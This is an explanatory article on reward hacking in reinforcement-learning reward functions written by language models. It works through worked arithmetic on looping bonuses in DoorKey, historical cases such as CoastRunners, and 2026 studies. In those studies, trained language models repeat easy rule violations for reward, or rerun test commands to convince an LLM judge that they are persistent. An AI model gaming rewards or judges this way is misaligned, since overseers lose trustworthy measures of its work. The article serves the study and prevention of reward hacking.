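# Reward hacking in reward functions written by language models: repeated event exploitation and goal mismatch in shaping terms

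## How language models write reward functions

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. A reward function assigns a number to each action the program takes, and the training procedure adjusts the program to increase the total. People have usually written reward functions by hand. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to write them. These models can turn a short description of a task into working reward code.

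A reward function only approximates what the designer wants, whether a person or a language model writes it. *Reward hacking* means gaining reward under the function as written while doing badly at the intended task. Much of the risk comes from the small rewards for intermediate steps that a language model adds to speed up learning, because a trained program may collect them without completing the task.

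### Rewards, returns and shaping

The running example is DoorKey-8×8, a small puzzle from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds for research. An agent in a walled 8×8 grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green goal square. Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the official documentation page, lists seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens the door) and done. The page marks drop and done as unused in this task, but the agent can still choose them.

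The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, in practice a neural network. An *episode* is one attempt at the puzzle. It ends when the agent reaches the goal or when the step limit, a setting named max_steps, runs out. Failure pays 0, and success pays

1 − 0.9 × (step_count / max_steps),

so a quick solution earns more than a slow one. The documentation page puts no number on the limit. With a limit of 640 steps, say, ten for each cell of the grid, an agent that reaches the goal at step 40 earns 0.94 and one that arrives at step 600 earns 0.16.

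Training pushes the policy towards a high *return*, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the main experimental study of failures in rewards written by language models, uses a γ of 0.99. A reward 40 steps away then counts for about two thirds as much as an immediate one, and a reward 100 steps away for a little over a third.

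DoorKey's reward is *sparse*, meaning that the agent gets no reward until it reaches the goal. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, so it has no reward to learn from until it happens to pick up the key, open the door and reach the goal. A *dense* reward gives some signal at most steps, such as a number that rises as a robot's hand nears an object. When Wang and colleagues trained policies on DoorKey's own reward for 3,000 episodes, the average success rate at the end was 2.3%, compared with 100% with bonuses that a person had designed and tuned.

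Those bonuses are *shaping terms*, which add reward for an intermediate event or state. There is a proof that one family of them, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't apply to the bonuses that people and language models usually write.

*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain from shaping on its hardest task, Level-Based Foraging. In this task, three agents on an 8×8 grid must work together to collect food. They can collect an item only when the combined levels of the agents loading it at the same moment exceed the item's level. The researchers trained teams for 100,000 episodes under each of five random seeds and counted an episode as a success if the team collected at least one item. Teams without shaping succeeded in 0.1% of episodes,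 while teams with shaping terms weighted by a language model succeeded in over 94% under all three schedules tested for updating the weights.

The language model read an instruction in plain English and set five weights, each between 0 and 5, on features that the researchers had designed by hand, such as nearness to food. It wrote no code. Keddouri and colleagues concede that fixed, hand-chosen weights would plausibly have let the team learn the task too, but they did not run that comparison. The result is therefore good evidence that shaping helps when reward is sparse, but weak evidence that using a language model helps. The gain from shaping also depends on how badly the team does without it. In a small StarCraft battle that teams trained without shaping already won 98.8% of the time, the best shaped teams gained about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

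### Three signals and two models

With shaping, there are three quantities to distinguish. The *task's own reward* is what the environment gives, which in DoorKey is the goal formula above. The *shaped reward* is the task's own reward plus all the shaping terms, and training maximizes this sum. The *task metric* measures whether the agent did the task, for example the share of episodes in which it reached the goal. In DoorKey, the task metric and the task's own reward are close but not identical, since an agent that reaches the goal slowly gets little reward but still counts as a full success.

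Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, put the separation into a formula, borrowing a definition from earlier work on reward design. Let M be the environment, R a candidate reward function, and A_M(R) the policy that comes out of training on R in that environment. Let F be a fitness function, their name for the task metric, which gives any finished policy a score. The designer looks for the R that makes

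F(A_M(R))

as large as possible. The designer can obtain F only by submitting a policy and reading off its score. Nothing in the formula requires R to resemble F. An odd-looking reward that trains a good policy is a good reward by this standard, and a sensible-looking one that trains a bad policy is a bad reward, which is why reading the code settles less than one might hope.

The language model writes the reward function, and a separate policy, usually a far smaller network, learns from it. Only the policy acts in the grid, and it never sees the task description. It receives observations and, during training, is updated using the reward. In the foraging study, the language model's weights stayed frozen throughout. The same is true of the other systems described below, where the language model improves its code only through new text in its prompt.

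When a policy collects a bonus over and over, it is exploiting a faulty rule that the language model wrote. The policy is a separate network, and the language model does not benefit from the flaw because it is not trained on this reward. In other cases of reward hacking, a language model is itself trained on a reward and learns to exploit it.

### From task description to revised code

Designing rewards by hand is slow and often unsatisfactory. Ma and colleagues cite a survey of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal. A language model can write the reward function instead, and most systems that use one place it in the same loop.

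The prompt contains a sentence or two about the task and a description of the interface, meaning the variables the reward code may read. Ma and colleagues paste in the simulator's source code, with any existing reward code removed. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a compact summary of the environment written as Python classes and, optionally, a worked example from another task. In the MiniGrid experiments of Wang and colleagues, the interface includes the agent's position, what it is carrying, the step count and a short text describing the latest event.

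The language model writes a Python function, and the system checks that it runs. Xie and colleagues return error messages to the model until the errors disappear, which cut the error rate from 10% to almost zero. Wang and colleagues run each function in a sandbox, an isolated environment that permits only a few operations, and allow up to three retries. These checks catch code that crashes, but they don't catch a function that runs cleanly and rewards the wrong behavior.

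A new policy then trains on the shaped reward. This step takes the most compute, so Wang and colleagues first test a function in a *probe run*, a short training run of 500 episodes, before the full run of 3,000. The language model then receives some information about how training went and revises its code.

The systems differ most in what that account contains. Xie and colleagues show people videos of the trained policy and pass the viewers' comments to the language model. In one case, the instruction was for a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, but it didn't specify an orientation, and the policy learned to lie with the torso the wrong way up. A user wrote that the torso "should be top down, not bottom up", the language model rewrote the reward, and the next policy lay down in the requested orientation. On the harder task of stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised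 the success rate of some policies from zero to nearly 100%, though the comments helped much less when the first draft of the reward was poor.

On 13 of 17 robot-manipulation tasks, Text2Reward's functions did about as well as expert-written ones or better, in both success rate and speed of learning. Six further movement tasks, such as a back flip, had no expert-written reward. The researchers judged success on these themselves from videos, and reported success rates of 94% to 100%.

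Eureka used search instead of a human viewer. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions. Eureka trained a policy on each, scored the policies with the fitness function F, and gave the best candidate back to GPT-4 as the starting point for the next 16. Each search had five rounds, for a total of 80 candidates, and the researchers ran the search five times for each environment.

The score alone does not show which part of a reward helped. Eureka therefore asks the language model for functions that report each component separately, and tracks the components and F during training. Ma and colleagues call the resulting text summary "reward reflection". If a penalty for fast spinning stays flat throughout training, the model can use the summary to identify the term as ineffective and rescale or replace it. In their published example, a robot hand has to turn an object. Successive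 edits changed a constant in the rotation term, replaced the raw distance between fingers and object with a bounded function, and added a penalty on spin.

Eureka's rewards beat expert human rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which if anything favored them in the comparison. However, Eureka's search could check the task metric F after every candidate, which also gives some protection against reward hacking. A reward function that lets a policy accumulate shaped reward while failing the task scores badly on F and drops out of the search, even if nobody identifies the flaw. This protection depends on how well F measures the task, and it requires a full training run per candidate. Wang and colleagues object that such systems give little insight into why a generated reward fails, and this gap motivates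 their own study.

Later work has mostly improved the search. Eureka searches greedily, keeping only the best function from each round and dropping the other fifteen, including any weak function that one good edit would have made strong. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the functions in a tree, where each node stores a function with the reasoning behind it, its score and the feedback from training. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard technique, chooses which node to develop next by balancing high scores against less explored branches. The language model can then change the function's structure or only its weights, reuse components from high-scoring functions elsewhere in the tree, reason over the chain of edits that led to the current node, or write a function unlike earlier attempts. Since early functions on hard tasks often score near zero, the model also rates how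 likely each one is to produce an expert-level policy, and that rating helps guide the search.

With GPT-4o as the writer and the same budget of 80 functions on seven tasks, RF-Agent reached an average normalized score of 2.68, against 2.00 for Eureka. On this scale, the task metric used directly as a reward scores 0 and the human reward scores 1. A cabinet task inflates both averages because the human reward barely beat the task metric there, which turns small absolute gains into very large normalized scores. Without that task, the published per-task results average about 1.34 for RF-Agent and 1.19 for Eureka. The lead is larger with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, at roughly 1.25 to 0.83 on the same six tasks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs many rounds of policy training and a lot of compute. RF-Agent also has the same objective as Eureka, a high F(A_M(R)), but uses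 a better search method.

### A reward function for DoorKey-8×8

The function below gives one bonus for the key and one for the door. It simplifies a reward function that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote for Wang and colleagues. The original also rewarded every step spent holding the key and applied a penalty late in the episode.

```python
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
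    shaped = reward                      # the task's own reward

    if info["carrying_type"] == "key" and not state.get("key_paid"):
        shaped += 0.2                    # shaping term: the key
        state["key_paid"] = True

    if "opened door" in info["event_text"].lower() and not state.get("door_paid"):
        shaped += 0.25                   # shaping term: the door
        state["door_paid"] = True

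    return shaped, state
```

The training program calls this function after every step. It passes in the observation, the action, the environment's own reward for that step, two markers for the end of the episode, and the `info` fields that describe the situation. The last argument, `state`, is a small memory that lasts for one episode. The function uses it to record which bonuses it has given, so each of the two is a *one-time bonus*, given at most once per episode.

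The three signals now come apart. The totals below again assume a limit of 640 steps and leave out discounting.

| Episode | Task's own reward | Shaped reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door, goal at step 40 | 0.94 | 1.39 | yes |
| Key, door, goal at step 600 | 0.16 | 0.61 | yes |
| Key, door, never the goal | 0 | 0.45 | no |
| No key | 0 | 0 | no |

An agent that opens the door and then wanders until time runs out scores zero on the task metric, but it still earns about three quarters of the shaped reward of an agent that reaches the goal slowly. Discounting further reduces the advantage of reaching the goal. With γ at 0.99, the 0.16 reward for arriving at step 600 is worth less than 0.001 at the first step, while bonuses collected early keep most of their value. A policy that has learned to fetch the key and open the door quickly therefore has little to gain from reaching the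 goal at the very end.

Reaching the goal still always adds reward, and an agent that avoids the goal can collect at most 0.45. This limit exists only because of the two flags in `state`.

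## Repeated event exploitation: bonuses that can be collected again and again

The flags in the DoorKey function are easy to leave out. Suppose the language model had omitted the one for the door. In MiniGrid, toggling an open door closes it, and toggling it again reopens it. An agent standing in front of the door could open it on every second step and, as long as each opening appeared in the event text, collect 0.25 each time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total value of these rewards is about 12.6 at the first opening, while reaching the goal gives less than 1.

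*Repeated event exploitation* means that an agent collects the same shaping bonus many times without getting closer to finishing the task. It requires that the event triggering the bonus can happen again within the episode, that each repetition brings a net gain in reward, and that finishing the task stops the agent from collecting more.

The condition about finishing gets the least attention, because most environments end the episode at success and designers rarely think of that as part of the reward. But it means that an agent that steps onto the green square receives the goal reward and gives up all the bonus reward it could still have collected. If the agent could keep collecting the bonus after reaching the goal, it could finish first, and the bonus would no longer compete with the task.

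### What a loop is worth

Let the event pay b, and let the agent be able to repeat it every c steps. Counted from the first payment, the income is

b + γ^c·b + γ^(2c)·b + … = b / (1 − γ^c)

A goal reward of G that the agent reaches after T steps is worth

γ^T · G

If there are no other rewards, the loop is the better choice under the shaped reward whenever the first amount is larger than the second. The sum is for an endless episode. With H steps left, it is multiplied by about 1 − γ^H, which at γ = 0.99 is 0.998 for 640 steps and 0.63 for 100.

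Small bonuses are dangerous when an agent can collect them repeatedly, because the discounted total is the bonus divided by 1 − γ^c, where c is the number of steps between collections. With γ at 0.99, this multiplies a bonus by 100 if the agent can collect it on every step, by about 50 if on every second step, and by about 6 if once in 18 steps. Wang and colleagues prompted their language model to keep bonuses small compared with a goal reward of about 1. A bonus of 0.01 meets that requirement, but an agent that collects it on every step gets a discounted total of 1, about as much as the goal reward.

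One function in their study added 0.02 for each forward move. DoorKey's outer wall leaves a 6×6 interior, which an inner wall containing the door splits into two rooms. If the first room is three cells wide and six long, a lap around its edge takes 14 forward moves and four turns, or 18 steps. The bonuses for a lap add up to 0.28, or 0.259 after discounting to the start of the lap. Using the formula, we divide 0.259 by 1 − 0.99^18, which is 0.165, and get 1.57 for walking in circles forever.

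If the agent instead finishes the task at step 30, with the same 640-step limit, the goal reward is 0.958, or 0.71 after discounting. The agent also receives a bonus of 0.02 for each forward move on the way. If 22 of its 30 steps are forward moves, spread evenly, they add 0.38 after discounting, for a total of 1.09. Even if all 30 steps earned the bonus, which is impossible because the agent has to pick up the key and open the door, the total would be only 1.23.

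| Behavior over one episode | Shaped reward, discounted | Shaped reward, plain sum | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at step 30, with 22 forward moves | 1.09 | 1.40 | yes |
| Circling until step 640 | 1.56 | 9.96 | no |

The undiscounted sums differ far more than the discounted ones, because discounting gives little weight to most of a long episode. The step limit has little effect on the ranking. With a limit of 100 steps, circling would still be worth about 1.0 and finishing at step 30 about 0.92.

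A faster route doesn't help either, because an agent that has opened the door and stands right in front of the goal still gets more reward by not finishing, however quickly it got there. Stepping forward gives a little under 1 and ends the episode. Turning away and circling in the second room, which is two cells wide in this layout, is worth about 1.5.

The result depends on the bonus for each forward move and the discount factor γ, both of which a designer might change for other reasons. If the bonus were less than about 0.012, the loop would be worth less than the goal. If the bonus stayed at 0.02 but γ fell from 0.99 to 0.98, the loop would be worth only about 0.8, again less than the goal. The same reward code can therefore give more reward for the task under one training setup and for the loop under another. The prompt template published by Wang and colleagues includes advice on the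 size of bonuses but doesn't give the language model the discount factor.

A policy that tracked time perfectly could do slightly better than circling until the end. In about the last seven steps, continuing the loop yields less than the 0.1 reward still available at the goal, so the ideal policy would circle for more than 600 steps and then step onto the goal, and the episode would count as a success. Training is unlikely to find this behavior because the policy's input is a 7×7 patch of nearby cells with no step count, and because a reward that late is discounted to almost nothing at the start of the episode.

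### Why an untrained policy finds the loop first

The comparison so far assumes that the policy is equally able to complete the task or collect the bonus repeatedly. Early in training, it is much less likely to learn the task than this comparison suggests, because it learns only from rewards it receives in its own episodes.

An untrained policy moves forward about once in seven steps, so it collects its first bonus almost immediately. Each update can then make forward moves a little more likely, which slightly increases the reward in the next episodes. The reward for reaching the goal has no effect on this process until the agent first gets there.

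Even an agent that occasionally reaches the goal can expect little reward from it. If the agent succeeds in 2.3% of episodes, the average without shaping, and every success comes by step 30, its expected discounted reward from the goal is about 0.016, less than the reward for one forward move.

As forward moves become more likely, the agent spends fewer steps picking things up and toggling the door, so it has fewer chances to discover the goal. Wang and colleagues' training setup includes a term that rewards randomness in the policy's choices, which should slow this shift but cannot supply the missing goal reward. The agent may therefore keep circling even when the bonus is below the 0.012 threshold. Finishing is then the best policy under the shaped reward, but an agent that has settled into circling may never get the experience it needs to learn this.

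### Three ways to collect the same payment twice

In the simplest form, the agent collects a bonus at every step. This can happen when a line of code tests for a state but the designer meant to reward an event. In the DoorKey function, the line for the key checks whether the agent is carrying it, which stays true on every step after the pickup. Without its flag, the line would give 0.2 per step, for reward worth 20, even though it reads like a bonus for picking up the key. The line for the door checks for an event, so without a flag it would repeat its bonus only when the agent opened the door again.

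That second mistake leaves an event that the agent can undo and redo. This can happen with the key if the code checks the event text for the words "picked up", as the language model's original function did. An agent could drop the key in front of itself and pick it up again, which takes two steps. Without a flag, a bonus of 0.2 for each pickup adds up to about 10. A designer could easily overlook this, since the task never requires the agent to drop anything. In some environments, the agent doesn't even have to undo the event, such as a game that puts a target back after the player has hit it.

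The third form is payment for approach without a charge for retreat. Let d be the distance to the goal, and let the shaping term pay

k × max(0, d before the step − d after the step)

An agent that repeatedly walks towards the goal and back earns reward on every outward trip and loses none on the return.

DoorKey gives some protection against this because turning takes time. If the bonus k is 0.02 per cell, stepping back and forth between two neighboring cells takes six steps, four of them turns, and earns one bonus, so the loop is worth 0.34. Pacing the full length of the room earns five bonuses every 14 steps and is worth 0.75, still less than the goal. The bonus would have to rise to about 0.026 per cell before pacing was worth more than reaching the goal. In an environment where reversing direction takes no time, or where the agent can steer in a smooth curve, a much smaller bonus is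 enough to make pacing worth more.

If the shaping term subtracts as much reward for a step away from the goal as it adds for a step closer, the agent gains nothing by moving away and coming back. Potential-based shaping extends this idea to any function that scores states, so the shaping rewards cancel over every loop.

### Reward flooding in functions written by a language model

The function that gave a reward of 0.02 for forward moves led to a success rate of about 5% on DoorKey-8×8, compared with an average of 58.3% over all functions that the language model wrote in a single attempt. Wang and colleagues report that the agent accumulated a high shaped reward and "learned to walk in circles collecting step rewards", as expected from the calculation above.

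Wang and colleagues describe the reward once as applying to each forward step and once as applying to every forward action. An agent facing a wall can choose the forward action without moving. If the function rewarded the action alone, pushing against a wall on every step would yield 2.0, more than the 1.57 from walking in circles. The reported circling therefore fits a reward for actual movement somewhat better. This isn't conclusive, because a policy may find a good loop and never discover a better strategy.

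They call this failure *reward flooding*, in which continuous per-step rewards dominate the shaped reward and mask the signal of task completion. Flooding overlaps with repeated event exploitation, but the two are different. An agent that repeatedly opens and closes a door is exploiting a repeated event, but no per-step reward is involved. Per-step rewards can also obscure the goal reward during learning, even before the policy has settled into any loop.

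Another case comes from the first draft of the function that the previous section simplified. In that draft, Claude Haiku 4.5 added 0.01 to the reward for every step on which the agent held the key and the door was still closed. Here the bonus stops when the door opens, well before the agent reaches the goal, so the agent has an incentive to stop halfway through the task.

Suppose the agent reaches the door with the key at step 15. Standing there until time runs out yields about 0.99, after a small deduction for the function's penalty late in the episode. Opening the door yields 0.25 at once, and the goal reward follows when the agent reaches the goal. The total is 1.12 if that takes another ten steps, but 0.98 if it takes another 25, which is slightly less than the agent would get by standing still.

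A policy that has learned a short route to the goal therefore gains a little by opening the door. A policy that can open the door but has not yet found the goal gives up 0.99 for 0.25. An inexperienced policy has the same disadvantage in the forward-move case, but it matters more here because the function does favor the task for a skilled policy close to the goal.

In the probe run, the policy trained on this draft reached 29% success. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to flooding from the holding bonus. The arithmetic makes that explanation plausible. But the next revision both removed the bonus and added a term for progress across the grid, so the improvement that followed can't be credited to either change alone.

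Haiku wrote the holding bonus even though the prompt asked for one-time bonuses and told the model to use the `state` memory to enforce this. The model did so for the key and the door. It then added the holding bonus on a separate line, without a flag and in an amount that looked negligible next to the goal reward.

The choice of function affected success much more than luck in training did. When Wang and colleagues kept one generated function for DoorKey-8×8 and changed only the random seed of the training run, success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The standard deviation was 47.5 points when they kept the seed and changed the function. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for most of the failures, although the 0.3 figure comes from a single function and doesn't show that every flawed function fails consistently.

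The label comes from a qualitative audit, which Wang and colleagues treat as descriptive evidence. They found flooding repeatedly in the functions Haiku wrote under a basic prompt. Other models or fuller prompts may produce it more or less often.

### The bicycle, the soccer player and the boat

People made this mistake long before language models wrote reward functions. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

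Riding in circles scores well under that reward. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, a rider circling at constant speed collects 1/π, or about a third, as much per second as one heading straight for the goal, but can keep collecting it indefinitely, whereas the straight ride ends on arrival. Randløv and Alstrøm also pointed out that circles of a certain size are physically very stable for a bicycle. The agent was still learning to stay upright, so circling protected it from falls.

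Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell retold the story a year later in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), the paper that proved the result about potential-based shaping. They added a case they had heard from David Andre and Astro Teller, who were training a soccer-playing robot and rewarded it for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

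The bicycle agent exploited a reward for approach, whereas the soccer robot exploited a reward for an event that it could repeat by moving back slightly and then forward again. A touch takes almost no time, so c in the formula is tiny and even a small reward per touch adds up quickly.

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016), a post on OpenAI's blog, describes the best-known example, an agent trained to play the boat racing game CoastRunners. Most players would take the aim to be finishing the course ahead of the other boats, but the game doesn't directly reward progress along the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI trained the agent on that score.

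The agent found a lagoon away from the main course where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but none of this lowered its score enough to matter. Although it never finished the race, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

All three conditions hold in CoastRunners. The targets come back, fire and collisions carry little penalty, and crossing the finish line would stop the agent from earning more points. The reward was the game's own score, whereas the bicycle and soccer rewards included shaping terms that researchers added for training. The score works well for people because they already want to win the race. Clark and Amodei included no separate task reward, so the agent had even less reason to finish than the DoorKey agent did.

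These reports are anecdotes, and some have changed in the retelling. Ng, Harada and Russell describe the bicycle's circles as tiny, although the original paper gives a radius of tens of meters. The published account of the soccer case is a few second-hand sentences with no numbers. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to make such accounts more reliable. They collect 26 accounts of unexpected behavior in machine learning, 16 of them newly documented and told by the researchers involved. They also contacted the researchers behind some of the others to check or add details.

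A collection like that can establish that agents exploit rewards in many kinds of system, but not how often they do, because people write down surprising cases and forget ordinary ones. The older stories are most useful for their mechanism, which is simple enough to check with arithmetic.

### When a language model collects the payments

In all these cases, the learner was a policy for moving around a grid, a track or a field. Two papers from 2026 describe problems with repetition when the policy is a language model trained on a reward that people designed.

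Discounting offers less protection in language model training. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that researchers commonly set γ to 1 for this training, since every response has a finite length. With γ at 1, the formula b/(1 − γ^c) no longer gives a finite number. A bonus of b that the model collects n times is worth n·b, and only a length limit or an explicit rule about repeats keeps the total down.

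*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) needed such a rule. It trains a small language model to act as an auditor that poses as a customer, chats with an automated flight-booking assistant and tries to get the assistant to break any of its 20 operating rules. These include quoting prices only in US dollars and asking for confirmation before a booking. The auditor earns a reward when a checking program finds a violation.

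Some rules are far easier to trigger than others. One requires the assistant to mention premium options when they are available, and the assistant can break it in almost every reply. Booking rules apply only if the conversation reaches a booking. If every violation earned the same reward each time, the auditor could score well by asking for slight variations on one flight search to get the same omission repeatedly. An operator who wants to know which rules are weak would learn very little from that.

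Mishra and colleagues therefore reduce the reward for repeats. Each rule has a severity between 0.5 and 4. The first violation of a rule in a conversation receives credit equal to the rule's full severity, the second receives half, and any further ones receive none, so the total for each rule is at most 1.5 times its severity per conversation. This is close to a one-time bonus, but a second instance still receives some credit as supporting evidence.

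In one test, a general reward for any violation replaced PROBE's credit for separate rules. The auditor trained on that reward produced the most violations of any auditor compared, but it exposed only 7 of the 20 rules. The same training method with PROBE's reward exposed 9. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so a difference of two rules is suggestive at best.

Repetition persisted, however. In a test of diminishing rewards alone, one auditor produced about 19 violations per conversation, and 78% of them involved the same three easy rules. That is roughly 15 violations, of which at most six would earn a reward in training. The rest were probably by-products, since an assistant that omits something in one reply tends to omit it in the next.

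The reward also starts afresh with each conversation, so an auditor can earn it from the three easy rules, reach the cap and do the same next time. PROBE's full reward includes a novelty term that, unlike the cap, works across conversations by giving more reward for rules the auditor has rarely triggered during training. Still, the three easy rules accounted for at least 77% of violations for every auditor trained on the full reward. Mishra and colleagues conclude that removing duplicates weakens the incentive to repeat but can't eliminate it, because the repeated omissions are genuine violations.

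Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, deal with a less direct kind of repetition. They train language models to repair software and carry out tasks in a terminal. The model gets a reward for solving the whole task and a smaller one for each stage of its work plan, depending on whether the stage met its stated conditions. Code checks some of the conditions, and a second language model judges the others.

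If a condition calls for repeated attempts to fix a problem and retest, the model could satisfy the judge by rerunning the same test command several times without fixing anything. Wang, Friedland and colleagues present this as something a policy may learn, not as a measured result.

The judge gives one verdict for the stage, and the training method averages over the steps within it, so ten reruns earn no more reward than the number needed to convince the judge. Rerunning a command is the easiest way to look persistent. As with the soccer robot, the action is easy to repeat, but the fault here is that the judge accepts reruns as evidence of persistence.

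Their defense is a set of simple programs that flag suspicious steps, such as consecutive repeats and commands that do nothing. A flagged step receives −1 or less, even in a run that solved the task, where it could otherwise have received as much as 1.5. The checks only lower rewards; adding even a small reward for each acceptable step would have given the model another reward it could collect repeatedly by taking more steps.

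The design also limits how much a run can gain by fooling the judge. A run that solves the task but fails a stage gets 0.5 for the steps in that stage, while a run that passes the stage but doesn't solve the task gets −0.8. Fooling the judge can raise a run's reward relative to other successful runs or other failed runs, but it can't raise a failed run above a successful one. The DoorKey function that rewards forward moves has no such limit, which is why circling could earn more than reaching the goal.

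A cap on repeats works only if the rewarded events are real. PROBE's early results relied on a language model to judge four of the 20 rules. When two human annotators labeled 208 of its decisions, they agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the judge matched them in only 39.6% of cases. For the rule about asking for confirmation, none of the violations the judge had flagged was genuine. During training, one auditor's count of flagged violations of that rule rose from 133 to 302, but a strict programmatic check confirmed none of them.

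## Goal mismatch: shaping terms that pay for the wrong thing

A flag limits how often a shaping term gives reward, but not which behavior it rewards. Dharna and colleagues imagine a household robot whose objective is to minimize visible clutter. The robot could meet this objective by hiding things under tables or in the wrong cabinets. It would need to do this only once, so limiting repeated rewards would not help.

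A shaping term has a *goal mismatch* if it rewards something other than the task, so that satisfying it even once can lead the agent away from the task. This can happen when a designer rewards a useful step as if it were the goal, misunderstands the environment, or rewards a measurement that the agent can raise without doing the task.

### Paying once and training again

When an agent collects shaping reward without doing the task, either repeated event exploitation or goal mismatch could often explain its behavior. Researchers can tell them apart by changing the reward function so that each shaping term gives reward at most once per episode, then training a new policy from scratch. If the new policy does the task, repetition caused the failure. If it still collects the shaping reward but fails the task, the term rewards the wrong thing.

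For a term that rewards an event, the change is to add a flag like the ones in the DoorKey function. A term that gives reward at every step according to a measurement, such as an object's height, has no single event to flag. It can instead reward only improvements on the measurement's best value so far in the episode, which limits the total reward to the improvement from the starting value to the best value.

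A low success rate after retraining isn't enough to show a mismatch. With a flag, the bonus for forward moves would add 0.02 only once, almost the same as no shaping. Success would probably stay low even though circling would earn nothing. A further run without the term would help identify the cause. If that policy does just as badly, the cause may be the sparse reward.

The test can also miss a faulty term. If a term rewards the wrong event, but the reward is too small to matter when given only once, the new policy will do the task and the fault will stay in the code.

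The soccer robot that vibrated against the ball is a clear case of repetition, since it would gain nothing from further touches if only the first were rewarded. CoastRunners is less clear. If each target gave points only once, the boat would have to leave the lagoon to score more, but it could still collect every target on the course and stop before the finish line. These conclusions, like those below, come from working through the reward rules, not from retraining.

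### A means paid as an end

In DoorKey, the key matters only because it opens the door. A bonus for picking it up rewards a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slight confusion of the two can make the worst possible policy look best.

The example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an *instrumental goal* with reward −1, and a *terminal goal* with a large reward M. At each step in the first two states, the agent can choose to move or stay. Moving from the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, so the trip takes 1/ε steps on average. Moving from the instrumental goal always reaches the terminal goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state.

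There are no episodes, and the measure of a policy is its average reward per step over an endless run. The best policy always moves, which gives

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1.

The definition of the confusion uses the *value* of a state, written V\*(s). This is the total reward, relative to the long-run average, that an agent following the best policy expects from that state onwards. The instrumental goal has a negative reward but a high value, because M is one step away. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the reward used in training. Then r̂ *conflates* reward and value if there are constants c > 0, k and β, with 0 < β ≤ 1, such that

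c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*

The number β is the degree of conflation. When β is near 0, r̂ is almost the true reward, and when β is 1, r̂ is the value. The constants c and k allow for rescaling or shifting the reward, which doesn't change how policies rank by average reward.

Theorem 1 considers rewards r̂ whose degree of conflation is at least some fixed β\* > 0 for every M and ε. It states that if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy π̂ that maximizes the average of r̂ has a true average reward of

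r_π̂ = −1

This holds however small β\* is. The proof shows that ε < β\*/3 and M > 9/β\*² are sufficient.

If M = 20 and ε = 1/50, a shaping term of 2 at the instrumental goal raises the reward there from −1 to 1, which is still only a twentieth of the reward at the terminal goal.

| Policy | True average reward | Average shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
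| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 |

Maximizing the shaped reward selects the worst policy. Solving the definition for β, the degree of conflation, gives about 0.10, and with these values of M and ε the failure begins at a β of about 0.07. The proof's conditions are much stricter than this example needs, since they require M to exceed 900 for β\* = 0.1.

The same shaping term is harmless if the agent can return to the terminal goal more often. With ε = 1/15, always moving earns an average shaped reward of 1.24, compared with 1 for staying at the instrumental goal. The ranking changes at ε = 1/19. A designer can't tell from the reward code alone whether the environment's ε is above or below that threshold.

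Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own rewards are well below average.

DoorKey loosely has both. The agent can reach the goal only once per episode, but it can stand at the closed door with the key, one of the most promising positions in the puzzle, until time runs out. Haiku's bonus for holding the key rewarded the agent for waiting there.

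This comparison is an analogy, because the theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work and say that their definition is probably too restrictive for real settings. The constants c, k and β can fit a wide range of rewards when there are three states, but almost no real reward function over thousands of states would be an exact mixture of r and V\*.

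### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

Their main example from a real environment comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on reward functions learned from human feedback, and one agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely.

In Marklund and colleagues' interpretation, the learned reward function rewarded the agent for being on the rung because the rung has high value. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect that reward only once, but it can stay on the ladder and keep being rewarded.

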